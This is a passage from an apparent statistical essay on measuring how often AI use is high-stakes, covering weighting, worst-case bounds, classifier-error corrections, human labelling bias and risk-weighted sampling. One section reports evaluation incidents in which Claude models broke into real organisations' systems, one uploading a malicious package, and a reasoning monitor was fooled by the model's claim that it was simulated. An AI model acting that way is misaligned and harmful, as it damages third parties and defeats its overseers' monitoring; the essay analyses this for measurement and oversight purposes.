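| Finance, API | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 10% |

The raw rate is 187 in 100,000, or 0.19%. The post-stratified rate is 50% × 0.1% + 25% × 0.4% + 15% × 0.2% + 10% × 2.0% = 0.38%. This is twice the raw rate because this provider handles little of the finance work that runs through APIs.

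More than half of the 0.38% comes from the ten high-stakes turns in the last row. With six instead of ten, the estimate would be 0.30%. Splitting the cells further, for example by country, would leave many with no high-stakes turns. Merging them would hide the difference that made weighting necessary.

Multilevel regression and post-stratification eases this problem by estimating all the cells together. The analyst fits a regression in which the log-odds that a turn is high-stakes equal a baseline plus one adjustment for the sector and another for the product. The estimate for finance work through an API then uses data from all finance work and all API work, not just the 500 turns in that cell. The model treats the sector adjustments as draws from one bell curve, whose width it estimates from the data. This pulls the estimates for sectors with few sampled turns towards the average and leaves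 those for well-sampled sectors almost unchanged. The analyst then predicts a rate for every cell and weights the cells as before.

Two sectors are too few for the bell curve to matter, but the regression alone lowers the rate in the last row from 2.0% to about 1.2%, and the overall rate from 0.38% to 0.31%. The lower figure is more stable but not necessarily closer to the truth. If companies automate their payments mainly through APIs, finance work there may be riskier than the separate adjustments for finance and for APIs imply, and the regression will have smoothed away a real difference. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) cites evidence of a similar failure in polls for the 2016 US election, many of which either didn't weight by education or ignored how education and race combine.

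The method can work very well with good information about the population. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues applied it to 750,148 interviews on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample, and the raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. After the researchers weighted the answers using 176,256 cells, their estimate on the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of the result.

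Analysts of AI use lack two kinds of data that made this possible. Wang and colleagues took the size of each cell from exit polls of about 100,000 voters, but no comparable survey covers AI use by sector and product. Their respondents had also said whom they voted for in 2008, which is an excellent predictor of a vote in 2012. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a record of what it had permission to change, and sector and product are much weaker predictors.

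### When use within a cell differs

Both methods assume that, within each cell, unobserved use is high-stakes as often as observed use. Better-chosen cells make this more plausible, but nobody can test it without the missing records.

The assumption fails if something other than sector and product, such as terms of use, steers risky work towards particular providers. In its 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic insisted that the military not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI then agreed to deploy its models on the department's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). In May, the broadcaster DW reported that the department had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, for "lawful operational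 use".

It is unclear how much, if any, of the use Anthropic refused went to its rivals. OpenAI said its agreement prohibits domestic mass surveillance and requires human responsibility for the use of force. But the rivals did get the classified work, and Anthropic's records of other government use would be a poor basis for estimates about it.

Weighting can make an estimate worse when it gives more weight to a kind of use whose sampled rate is much too low. Suppose (with invented figures) that government work is 5% of a strict provider's turns, and that 0.1% of that work and 0.3% of the provider's other work is high-stakes. The provider's raw rate is 0.29%. Across all providers, government work is 20% of use. The strict provider handles a tenth of it, and other providers handle the rest, of which 2% is high-stakes. If non-government work has the same 0.3% rate everywhere, the true overall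 rate is 0.60%. Post-stratification gives 80% × 0.3% + 20% × 0.1% = 0.26%, which is further from the true rate than the raw rate is.

### What a small correlation does to a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that selective recording causes in a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the target population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of whatever the analyst is measuring. For a yes-or-no category with an overall rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). The remaining term, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the whole population between being recorded and being high-stakes. Random sampling keeps it extremely close to zero. Otherwise, the sample is worth about

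effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

random draws from the target population.

In the invented month, f is 0.8, σ is √(0.004 × 0.996) = 0.0631, and the rate in the provider's logs is 0.1 percentage points too low. The correlation is −0.001 / (0.5 × 0.0631) = −0.0317, and the effective sample size is 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.0317²), or about 4,000. The provider's 800 million turns therefore estimate the overall rate no more accurately than 4,000 turns drawn at random from all use, of which about 16 would be high-stakes.

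This loss is separate from the loss due to clustering. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual effective sample size reflects extra variance but not selection bias.

Correlations with a rare category are always small when most use is recorded, so a correlation of −0.0317 does not show that the bias is negligible. Even if every high-stakes turn in the month had run outside the provider's logs, the correlation would have been only −0.127. The correlation also depends on how much the analyst samples. For a random sample of one million of the provider's turns, ρ would be about −0.0005, but the bias would still be 0.1 points and the effective sample size about 4,000.

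Elections let researchers measure ρ because the votes are counted. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, did the same calculation for 2024 and found that state samples of 85 to 4,222 people were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 22.

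Chooi also used the average correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 figures, which reduced the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had changed little in eight years. Nobody can do the same for AI use yet. The logs contain only recorded turns, so estimating ρ requires a full count to compare them with, and none exists.

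*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of the Facebook vaccination survey, objects that ρ leaves out errors other than sampling bias and doesn't show whether data are suitable for tracking trends. Both objections apply here, because a provider's labels may be wrong, and logs that understate how much high-stakes use occurs may still show that it is rising.

### Worst-case bounds

Even with no information about unobserved use, its rate must lie between 0% and 100%. The economist Charles Manski built a method on this observation in 1989. Suppose a provider covers 30% of use and finds that 0.2% of it is high-stakes (both figures are invented). Then

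lowest overall rate = 30% × 0.2% + 70% × 0% = 0.06%

highest overall rate = 30% × 0.2% + 70% × 100% = 70.06%

The gap between these worst-case bounds equals the unobserved share, here 70 percentage points, no matter how many turns the provider labels. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows that weighting by background characteristics can't narrow the gap either, unless the analyst makes assumptions about the missing cases.

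They apply the method to a 2024 presidential poll with 1,532 respondents and a response rate of 1.4%. The conventional estimate of Trump's support was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about people who didn't respond, the estimate was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming that support among those people was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, it was 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

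For a rare category, it is more natural to limit the ratio of the two rates than the difference between them. If the unobserved rate is at most k times the observed rate r, then

highest overall rate = r × (c + (1 − c) × k)

| Assumption about the unobserved rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% to 70.06% |
| At most 10 times the observed rate | 0.06% to 1.46% |
| At most 5 times | 0.06% to 0.76% |
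| At most twice | 0.06% to 0.34% |
| The same | 0.20% |

The range depends much more on the multiplier than on the provider's exact share. With a multiplier of five, the top of the range would be 0.84% if the provider covered 20% of use and 0.68% if it covered 40%.

Knowing which group has the higher rate is sometimes enough to bound the overall rate. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) assumed that infected people were at least as likely as others to get a COVID-19 test early in the pandemic. The infection rate in the population then couldn't exceed the rate among those tested, after allowing for infections the tests missed. By mid-April 2020, this upper bound on infections was enough to show that the fatality rate in Italy was well above that of influenza.

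The equivalent assumption for AI would be that recorded use is at least as likely to be high-stakes as unrecorded use, which would cap the overall rate at 0.2%. But customers with zero-retention agreements may well do riskier work than average. If unrecorded use is more likely to be high-stakes, the overall rate is at least 0.2%, and the upper bound stays at 70.06%.

### Justifying a multiplier

Rates from several providers that used the same definition would best support a multiplier. If those rates differed by at most a factor of three, a multiplier of five would be reasonable for similar providers that publish nothing. It would be harder to defend for a provider with very different terms or customers. The providers willing to publish may also be unusually alike.

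One provider's data can also help. Hartman and Huang suggest leaving out a known factor, measuring how much the weights change, and asking whether an unknown factor could plausibly change them as much. In the four-cell table, ignoring sector and product halves the estimate, so accounting for an unknown factor of similar strength might double it. The riskiest cell has a rate of 2.0%, about 11 times the raw rate. A multiplier of about 11 would therefore be safe if unobserved use consisted of the same four kinds of work at the same rates, in any proportions.

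An analyst could instead put an absolute limit on the unobserved rate. If a survey showed that the AI had permission to change anything valuable in at most 5% of unobserved turns, no more than 5% of those turns could be high-stakes, and the overall rate in the 30% example could not exceed 3.56%. This limit is weaker than the one from a multiplier of five, but permissions are easier to check in a survey than high-stakes turns are to count.

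Analysts can also work backwards from a decision. Hartman and Huang calculate how strong an unknown factor would have to be to change a poll's predicted winner. A 2020 poll put Joe Biden 4.57 points ahead in Michigan. To reverse that lead, the error in the weights would have to explain 11% of the variation in both the votes and the ideal weights. In North Carolina, where the poll had Biden 0.37 points behind, 1% would be enough.

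Suppose a regulator would act if more than 1% of all turns were high-stakes. In the 30% example, the overall rate would pass 1% only if the unobserved rate were more than 6.7 times the observed rate. People who disagree about the right multiplier can still discuss whether one that high is plausible.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Jiang and Ding note in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2018) that bounds without further assumptions are often too wide to be informative. A company could not use a range of 0.06% to 70.06% to decide how many reviewers to hire.

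But the records alone don't support a narrower range. A multiplier of five shrinks the range from 70 percentage points to 0.7, and all of that narrowing comes from the assumption. Much of the narrowing is uncontroversial, since hardly anyone would expect half of all unobserved turns to be high-stakes. The serious disagreement is over whether the range should end at 0.34%, 0.76% or 1.46%, and a single weighted estimate of 0.2% hides that disagreement. Manski's *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse* explores the middle ground between assuming nothing about missing answers and assuming they are like the observed ones. Publishing results for several multipliers would do the same for AI use.

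The lower bound is useful even without a multiplier. If the provider labels 0.06% of one billion turns in a month as high-stakes, and those labels are correct, there were at least 600,000 high-stakes turns that month, whatever happened elsewhere. That may be enough to justify a system for reporting incidents.

For polls, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range as the single estimate because it minimises the largest possible squared error. This is a poor rule for a rare category, because the midpoint of the worst-case range is 35%, which is implausibly high. With a multiplier of five, the midpoint is 0.41%.

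### What pooled and audited data would add

Suppose several providers that together cover 85% of use pooled their records and found a rate of 0.3% (again, invented figures). The worst-case range would be 0.26% to 15.26%. With a multiplier of five, it would narrow to 0.26% to 0.48%. The upper bound would then be less than twice the lower bound, compared with nearly 13 times when one provider covers 30%.

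Pooling would also give each provider's share in a common unit and show how much their rates differ, which is the evidence needed to justify a multiplier. The providers would have to remove duplicates, because a request sent through a marketplace may appear in the records of both the marketplace and the company whose model answered it.

An independent auditor could apply the same definition to every company and sample turns at random. If each company labels its own turns, a twofold difference between two companies' rates may only mean that one uses a stricter threshold. In the invented month, an auditor who labelled 10,000 random turns from the 200 million outside the provider's logs would find about 80 high-stakes ones, a rate of 0.8%. Combined with the logs, this gives an overall rate of 0.4%, with a margin of about ±0.04 points if the labels are correct and the turns are independent. The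 sample would correct an error that the 800 million logged turns could not. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests.

Even an auditor with access to every provider couldn't sample conversations with models people run on their own hardware, or conversations a provider deletes immediately. If these made up 5% of all use, they would leave a worst-case range five percentage points wide, more than ten times the overall rate of 0.4%.

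## Classifier error when the category is rare

Even an auditor who samples turns at random from every provider has to decide which turns are high-stakes. People can't read millions of transcripts, so most published figures come from a classifier, usually a language model with written instructions. Anyone who uses those figures has to correct for the classifier's mistakes.

### The apparent rate

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true high-stakes cases that it labels as such. Its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary cases that it wrongly labels high-stakes. (Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.) The flagged cases are a mixture of real ones and false alarms, so the share of all cases that the classifier flags, known as the apparent rate, is

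apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

As an invented example, suppose that 0.1% of turns are high-stakes and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among one million turns, it flags 900 of the 1,000 high-stakes turns and 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary ones. The apparent rate is 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged turns are actually high-stakes. The table shows results for the same classifier at other true rates.

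| True rate | Apparent rate | Share of flagged turns that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

A classifier that looks excellent on a common category can therefore be nearly useless on a rare one. If high-stakes use fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the apparent rate would barely move. Missed cases affect the apparent rate much less at these rates. At a true rate of 0.1%, the apparent rate would be 1.05% if sensitivity were 50% instead of 90%.

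Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the classifier's performance. This classifier labels 99.0% of the million turns correctly, but a program that labeled every turn ordinary would get 99.9% right.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for screening tests. It solves the formula above for the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

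apparent rate = false-positive rate + true rate × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

and therefore

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, as it should be.

The correction recovers the true rate here because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them from an audit. Suppose people check 1,000 ordinary turns and find that the classifier wrongly flagged ten. The best estimate of the false-positive rate is still 1%, but the 95% interval is about 0.48% to 1.83%. At 0.48%, the corrected rate would be 0.68%. Above 1.089%, it would be negative, and the analyst would have to report zero. The corrected rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 0.7%, even if the analyst knows the sensitivity exactly and the classifier has labelled a billion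 turns.

Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 percentage points would require auditing about 190,000 ordinary turns. Without the classifier, an analyst could reach the same margin by having people label only about 15,000 random turns, assuming the labelers made no mistakes.

### When the classifier flags nothing

The correction cannot work if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, an automated check failed none, but human review of them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

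When the apparent rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero or negative, so the corrected rate is at most zero, whatever the sensitivity.

An analyst who knew the check's sensitivity could at least set an upper limit on the true rate. Zero flags in 100 conversations is consistent with an apparent rate of up to 3.7%, so if the check caught half of all defects and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be at most 7.4%. But the check had caught none of the 23 defects, which is consistent with any sensitivity from zero to about 14%. If the sensitivity were below 3.7%, the check might flag none of the 100 conversations even if every one contained a defect.

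This happened mostly because of how the company had set up the check. A language model did read the conversations, and in a later set of 220 it noted a possible bug in 125. But it could score only three qualities: whether the agent understood the request, whether it kept to the brand's voice and how well it personalised the service. As a result, 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts ended up under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use those scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A count of high-stakes contexts could go wrong in the same way if the labelling scheme had categories for topic and tone but none for permissions.

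Even when a check flags something, its sensitivity must be measured in the same unit as the apparent rate. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the check catches about a fifth of recurring problems, and they show that an apparent rate of 10% would imply a true rate of roughly 30% to 55%. They describe this as an order-of-magnitude illustration because their sensitivity counts a problem once even if it recurs in many conversations, while an apparent rate per conversation counts it many times.

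### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many automatic labels with a few human ones. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or the false-positive rate at all. People label a random set of turns that the classifier has also labelled, and the analyst subtracts the classifier's average error on that set from its result on all the other turns:

estimated rate = flagged share of the large set − (flagged share of the checked set − true share of the checked set)

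Suppose the classifier flags 109 of 10,000 checked turns and human reviewers find that 10 of the 10,000 are high-stakes. The classifier's rate on the checked set is 0.99 percentage points too high, so subtracting that error from an apparent rate of 1.09% elsewhere gives 0.10%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this method is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen whenever the classifier is better than chance. The two methods are equally precise only if the classifier is perfect. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which magnifies any noise in the numerator.

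They also tested both methods on people's choices between the answers of two chatbots. Language models predicted each choice, and a random 10% of the human choices, fewer than 50 for each pair of chatbots, served as the checked set. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference. They were 27 to 30 points wide with a refinement called PPI++, which controls how much the classifier counts:

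estimated rate = true share of the checked set + λ × (flagged share of the large set − flagged share of the checked set)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

Those human choices were split about evenly between the two chatbots, and Chen and colleagues simulated only true rates between 10% and 90%. The comparison changes for a category as rare as 0.1%. The table uses Chen and colleagues' variance formulas and assumes 10,000 checked turns, a very large set of unchecked turns and a sensitivity of 90%.

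| Method | 95% margin with 1% false positives | 95% margin with 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.062 points | ±0.062 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.220 points | ±0.030 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.196 points | ±0.028 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.060 points | ±0.027 points |

With 1% false positives, ordinary prediction-powered inference does better than Rogan–Gladen, but its margin of error is three times as wide as it would be without the classifier's labels. The checked set contains about 100 false alarms and only ten real cases, so most of the error comes from chance variation in the number of false alarms. PPI++ avoids this problem by setting λ to about 0.08, which hardly uses the classifier. These margins are approximate because a bell curve fits a count of ten only roughly.

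With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the classifier cuts the margin of error by more than half, whichever correction method the analyst uses. For a rare category, reducing the false-positive rate therefore helps more than choosing the best correction. Choosing which turns people check, instead of drawing them all at random, can also make the estimate more precise for the same number of human labels.

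### How Anthropic and Stein checked their labels

In Anthropic's tool-call data, nearly all of Claude's mistakes about human involvement overstated it. The category "no human involved" therefore has few false alarms but an unknown number of missed cases, so the study undercounts high autonomy. When nearly all flagged cases are real, the true rate is roughly the apparent rate divided by the sensitivity. If Claude caught 80% of the calls without a human (an invented figure), the apparent share of 27% would imply a true share of 27% / 0.8, or about 34%.

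Anthropic explains that many transcripts contain text from a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a message the agent is moderating. The missed cases are therefore probably concentrated in automated processing of other people's messages, where nobody may be supervising the agent. A single correction for all tool calls would understate autonomy there and overstate it elsewhere.

Stein had people label tools and servers without seeing Claude's answers. This is a stricter test than asking whether Claude's answer is acceptable, because people may accept a label they would never have chosen. To measure how far the people agreed with each other, Stein used Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

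kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators looked for defects in the same 80 conversations and agreed on 72 of them, or 90%. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, so they would have agreed on 74.2% by chance, mostly because both found no defects in most conversations. Kappa is therefore (90 − 74.2) / (100 − 74.2) = 0.61. Fleiss' kappa extends this calculation to more than two annotators.

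Stein's 14 validators reached a kappa of 0.7 on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts, which is good agreement. Six validators reached only 0.3 on whether a server gives access to an open-ended environment. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because the validators disagreed about which servers belonged in the category.

The same six validators matched Claude's answer on generality 72% of the time. Claude put 14.3% of tools in the open-ended category. If the checked servers had a similar mix, someone who answered "narrow" every time would have matched Claude about 86% of the time. The 14.3% of tools (and the 45.4% of downloads) could differ a lot from what a careful person would count. The labels behind the 64.8% of downloads that were of action tools are much more reliable.

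Neither kappa nor overall agreement measures sensitivity for a rare category. If 0.1% of tools belonged to it, 14 people labelling 100 tools each would come across one or two. Accuracy on one question is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. In the original validation of Anthropic's tool for studying conversations privately, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) notes that this check covered only the topics of conversations and advises against citing it for judgements about behaviour. An error rate of 3% is fine for estimating that half of all use is software work, but it could be 30 times the true rate of a category that makes up 0.1% of use.

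The same document warns against asking Claude what went wrong in every conversation without letting it answer "nothing", because it will then find something, however minor. Anthropic also tells Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly when it names groups of conversations, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. That makes sense for discovering kinds of harm but not for estimating how often they occur, for which Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories.

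### Errors that depend on the case

Both corrections assume that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in the audit as in the traffic. This assumption fails if some kinds of turn are harder to label and make up a different share of the audit than of the traffic.

Suppose (with invented figures) that the false-positive rate is 0.2% for turns in short sessions and 5% for turns in long ones, perhaps because long transcripts contain more alarming-looking text. Long sessions supply 10% of the audited turns but 40% of all turns, so the average false-positive rate is 0.68% in the audit and 2.12% overall. If the true rate is 0.1% and the sensitivity is 90%, the classifier flags 2.21% of turns. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the audit's false-positive rate then gives an estimate of 1.7%, which is 17 times the true rate. A larger audit with the same mix of sessions would make this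 estimate look more certain without correcting the error.

An analyst can correct for classifier error in short and long sessions separately, then combine the results, weighting each by its share of all turns. Chen and colleagues sketch a more general version, in which the expected error depends on measured features of each case, but leave developing it to future work. This version can't adjust for a feature that nobody has recorded.

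Length can cause missed cases as well as false alarms. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the automated judge was moderately good at catching errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language. It was much worse at catching errors that were visible only when several turns were read together. In one example, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. The final reply alone would not reveal the danger. Similarly, a user may give an agent access to a live database in the first message, and the agent may change the database 200 calls later. A classifier that sees only the later call could easily mistake it for routine work.

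Errors can also cluster among heavy users, because one customer's agent may use the same unusual wording in every call, and the classifier then gets all of those calls wrong or none. If all ten errors in the audit of 1,000 turns came from one customer, the interval of 0.48% to 1.83% would be much too narrow, and the estimated error rate would depend on whether the audit included that customer.

### Real systems that look like simulations

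Some labels depend on facts that aren't in the transcript. For example, a person may review an agent's work the next morning, which would make the context less dangerous than it appears. Anthropic can't observe such reviews by its API customers, so its figures may overstate autonomy in some cases, even though Claude's labelling mistakes understate it in others. Human auditors reading the same transcripts would miss this error too.

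It can be just as hard to tell whether a system is real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

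A classifier that relied on the prompt would have labelled all of these runs as harmless tests. The runs were high-stakes even before any model did damage, because the agents had high autonomy and could reach real systems.

Here real activity looked like a test, which would lower the count, whereas the usual worry is that tests look real and inflate it. A similar error could arise in ordinary use. An engineer might tell an agent by mistake that it is working on a practice copy of a database when it has the password to the live one, and someone planning misuse might make the same false claim deliberately.

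Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs. In September 2026, it disclosed a fourth, from a set of transcripts that the first search had not covered. Correcting for classifier error could not have fixed this gap in coverage. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

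That is good evidence that such incidents were very rare in those transcripts, but weaker evidence about the scan's sensitivity. Finding all four known cases would be consistent with a sensitivity as low as 40% even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, which they weren't, because Anthropic already knew about them. Because the scan searched for harmful intrusions, it didn't count runs in which an agent could have reached real systems but didn't.

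Anthropic also tested whether automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three original incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model argued repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted the argument. The agent and the classifier therefore made related errors, which is a serious problem if both are versions of the same model.

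In one of Anthropic's experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that a provider could reduce such errors by labelling each turn twice, with and without the context, and having people check the disagreements. Removing the context entirely would make the classifier miss evidence spread over several turns.

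Records from outside the transcript are better where they exist. In its study of expertise in Claude Code, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatically logged data. Over 90% of the sessions Claude labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the logs. The rest aren't necessarily errors, since an agent can try to change code and fail. For high-stakes contexts, the equivalent would be network logs, lists of the passwords and keys an agent held, or a customer's records of who approved a release. A provider usually has few of these records for agents that customers run on their own systems.

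### People also miss rare cases

People get worse at recognising things they seldom see, yet every correction so far treats human labels as the truth. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect with images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous. It reanalyses an earlier laboratory experiment in which students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images.

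Taking a majority vote made this worse. If each person is right with probability p, the majority of three independent people is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p at 49%, each extra pair of voters makes the correct answer slightly less likely to win. Votes help with random slips, but not when most people make the same mistake.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in practice images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. When 20% of the practice images were also cancerous, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the others. Raising the cancerous share of the practice images to 50% reduced misses but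 increased false alarms.

Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped once the researchers averaged nine people's answers. Yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The best method missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. It used the practice images to learn how far off people's probabilities were, then adjusted both the individual answers and the averages. Adjusting only the individual answers raised individuals' miss rate to nearly 60%.

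The exact figures may not hold for transcripts, because judging a cell at a glance is very different from reading a transcript, and even 10% is a hundred times the rate in the example above. But Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with conversations. Of the eight conversations on which their two annotators disagreed, seven contained a real defect that one annotator had missed.

Human labels therefore also give only an apparent rate. Suppose reviewers read 15,000 random turns, of which 15 are high-stakes, and that they miss 40% of those and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest (invented figures). They would report nine real cases and about 75 false alarms, or a rate of 0.56% instead of 0.1%. A second reviewer could recheck the 84 flagged turns in an afternoon. In one of Zhang and colleagues' batches, a reviewer whose job was to refute each finding confirmed only 85 of 147. But if the recheck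 in the example removed every false alarm and kept the nine real cases, the estimate would fall to 0.06%, because the six missed cases would still be among the 14,916 turns that were not rechecked.

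## Sampling designs that find rare contexts

Reviewers who read randomly chosen sessions spend nearly all their time on ordinary ones. If 0.1% of sessions are high-stakes, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and finding 100 would take about 100,000 reviews. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate. However, oversampling the sessions that a classifier scores highly can give a narrower interval for the same number of labels.

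### Scoring first, then sampling

*Two-Phase Sampling Designs and Analysis Approaches for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) describes the general method, in which researchers use cheap information about everyone to decide who gets an expensive measurement. For agent sessions, it would have five steps:

1. Score every session cheaply, for example with a small classifier or from a list of the tools the agent used.
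2. Give each session a chance of selection that rises with its score but never falls to zero.
3. Draw the sample at random using those chances, and store the chance of every selected session.
4. Have reviewers label the selected sessions carefully, without showing them the scores.
5. Count each high-stakes session as one divided by its chance of selection.

The last step is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

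estimated number of high-stakes sessions = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the high-stakes sessions in the sample

A session with a 1-in-50 chance of selection therefore stands for 50 sessions.

This is unbiased no matter how poor the score is. Suppose two of four sessions are high-stakes, and the scoring system gives two sessions an 80% chance of selection and the other two a 10% chance. A good score gives the 80% chances to both high-stakes sessions, a mixed score gives them to one high-stakes and one ordinary session, and a poor score gives them to both ordinary sessions.

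| Score | Possible estimates and their probabilities | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 (4%), 1.25 (32%), 2.5 (64%) | 2 | 0.7 |
| Mixed | 0 (18%), 1.25 (72%), 10 (2%), 11.25 (8%) | 2 | 3.0 |
| Poor | 0 (81%), 10 (18%), 20 (1%) | 2 | 4.2 |

The average estimate is correct in every row because a session with a 10% chance of selection appears in a tenth of the samples and counts as ten sessions each time. A poor score only makes individual estimates less reliable. But if the mixed score gave one of the high-stakes sessions no chance of selection, the average would fall to one, and the error would be undetectable from the sample.

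### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest has used such a design every day for more than a year to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content. A picture with a million views therefore counts for a million times as much as a picture with one. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

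weight = views × (risk score + small constant)

The risk score comes from models Pinterest already uses for safety. The constant keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, and items without a score can receive the day's median. A language model then labels the sample, which is typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. The estimate weights each label by the inverse of that item's chance of selection.

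Sampling by both risk score and views found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues showed the gain in precision by simulating 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. Using the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower.

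They also made the simulated score much worse at separating violations from ordinary content. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval became 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval even more. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few items with tiny chances of selection dominated each estimate, so 10,000 labels gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones.

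The weights don't correct labelling mistakes. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a companion paper, calls its similar estimate unbiased for prevalence "as defined by the labeling rubric", but that prevalence may differ from what a careful expert would find. Dobi and colleagues could apply the Rogan–Gladen correction every day, but they normally publish the uncorrected rate and monitor the labeller's errors.

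Pinterest's team leaves the correction off by default, mainly because uncertainty about the false-positive rate makes it noisy for a rare category. If false positives are few compared with the measured rate, the correction hardly changes the estimate but widens its interval. The team also uses the figures largely to detect changes, and a steady error has little effect on a trend. It switches the correction on when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human ones approaches the smallest change it wants to detect.

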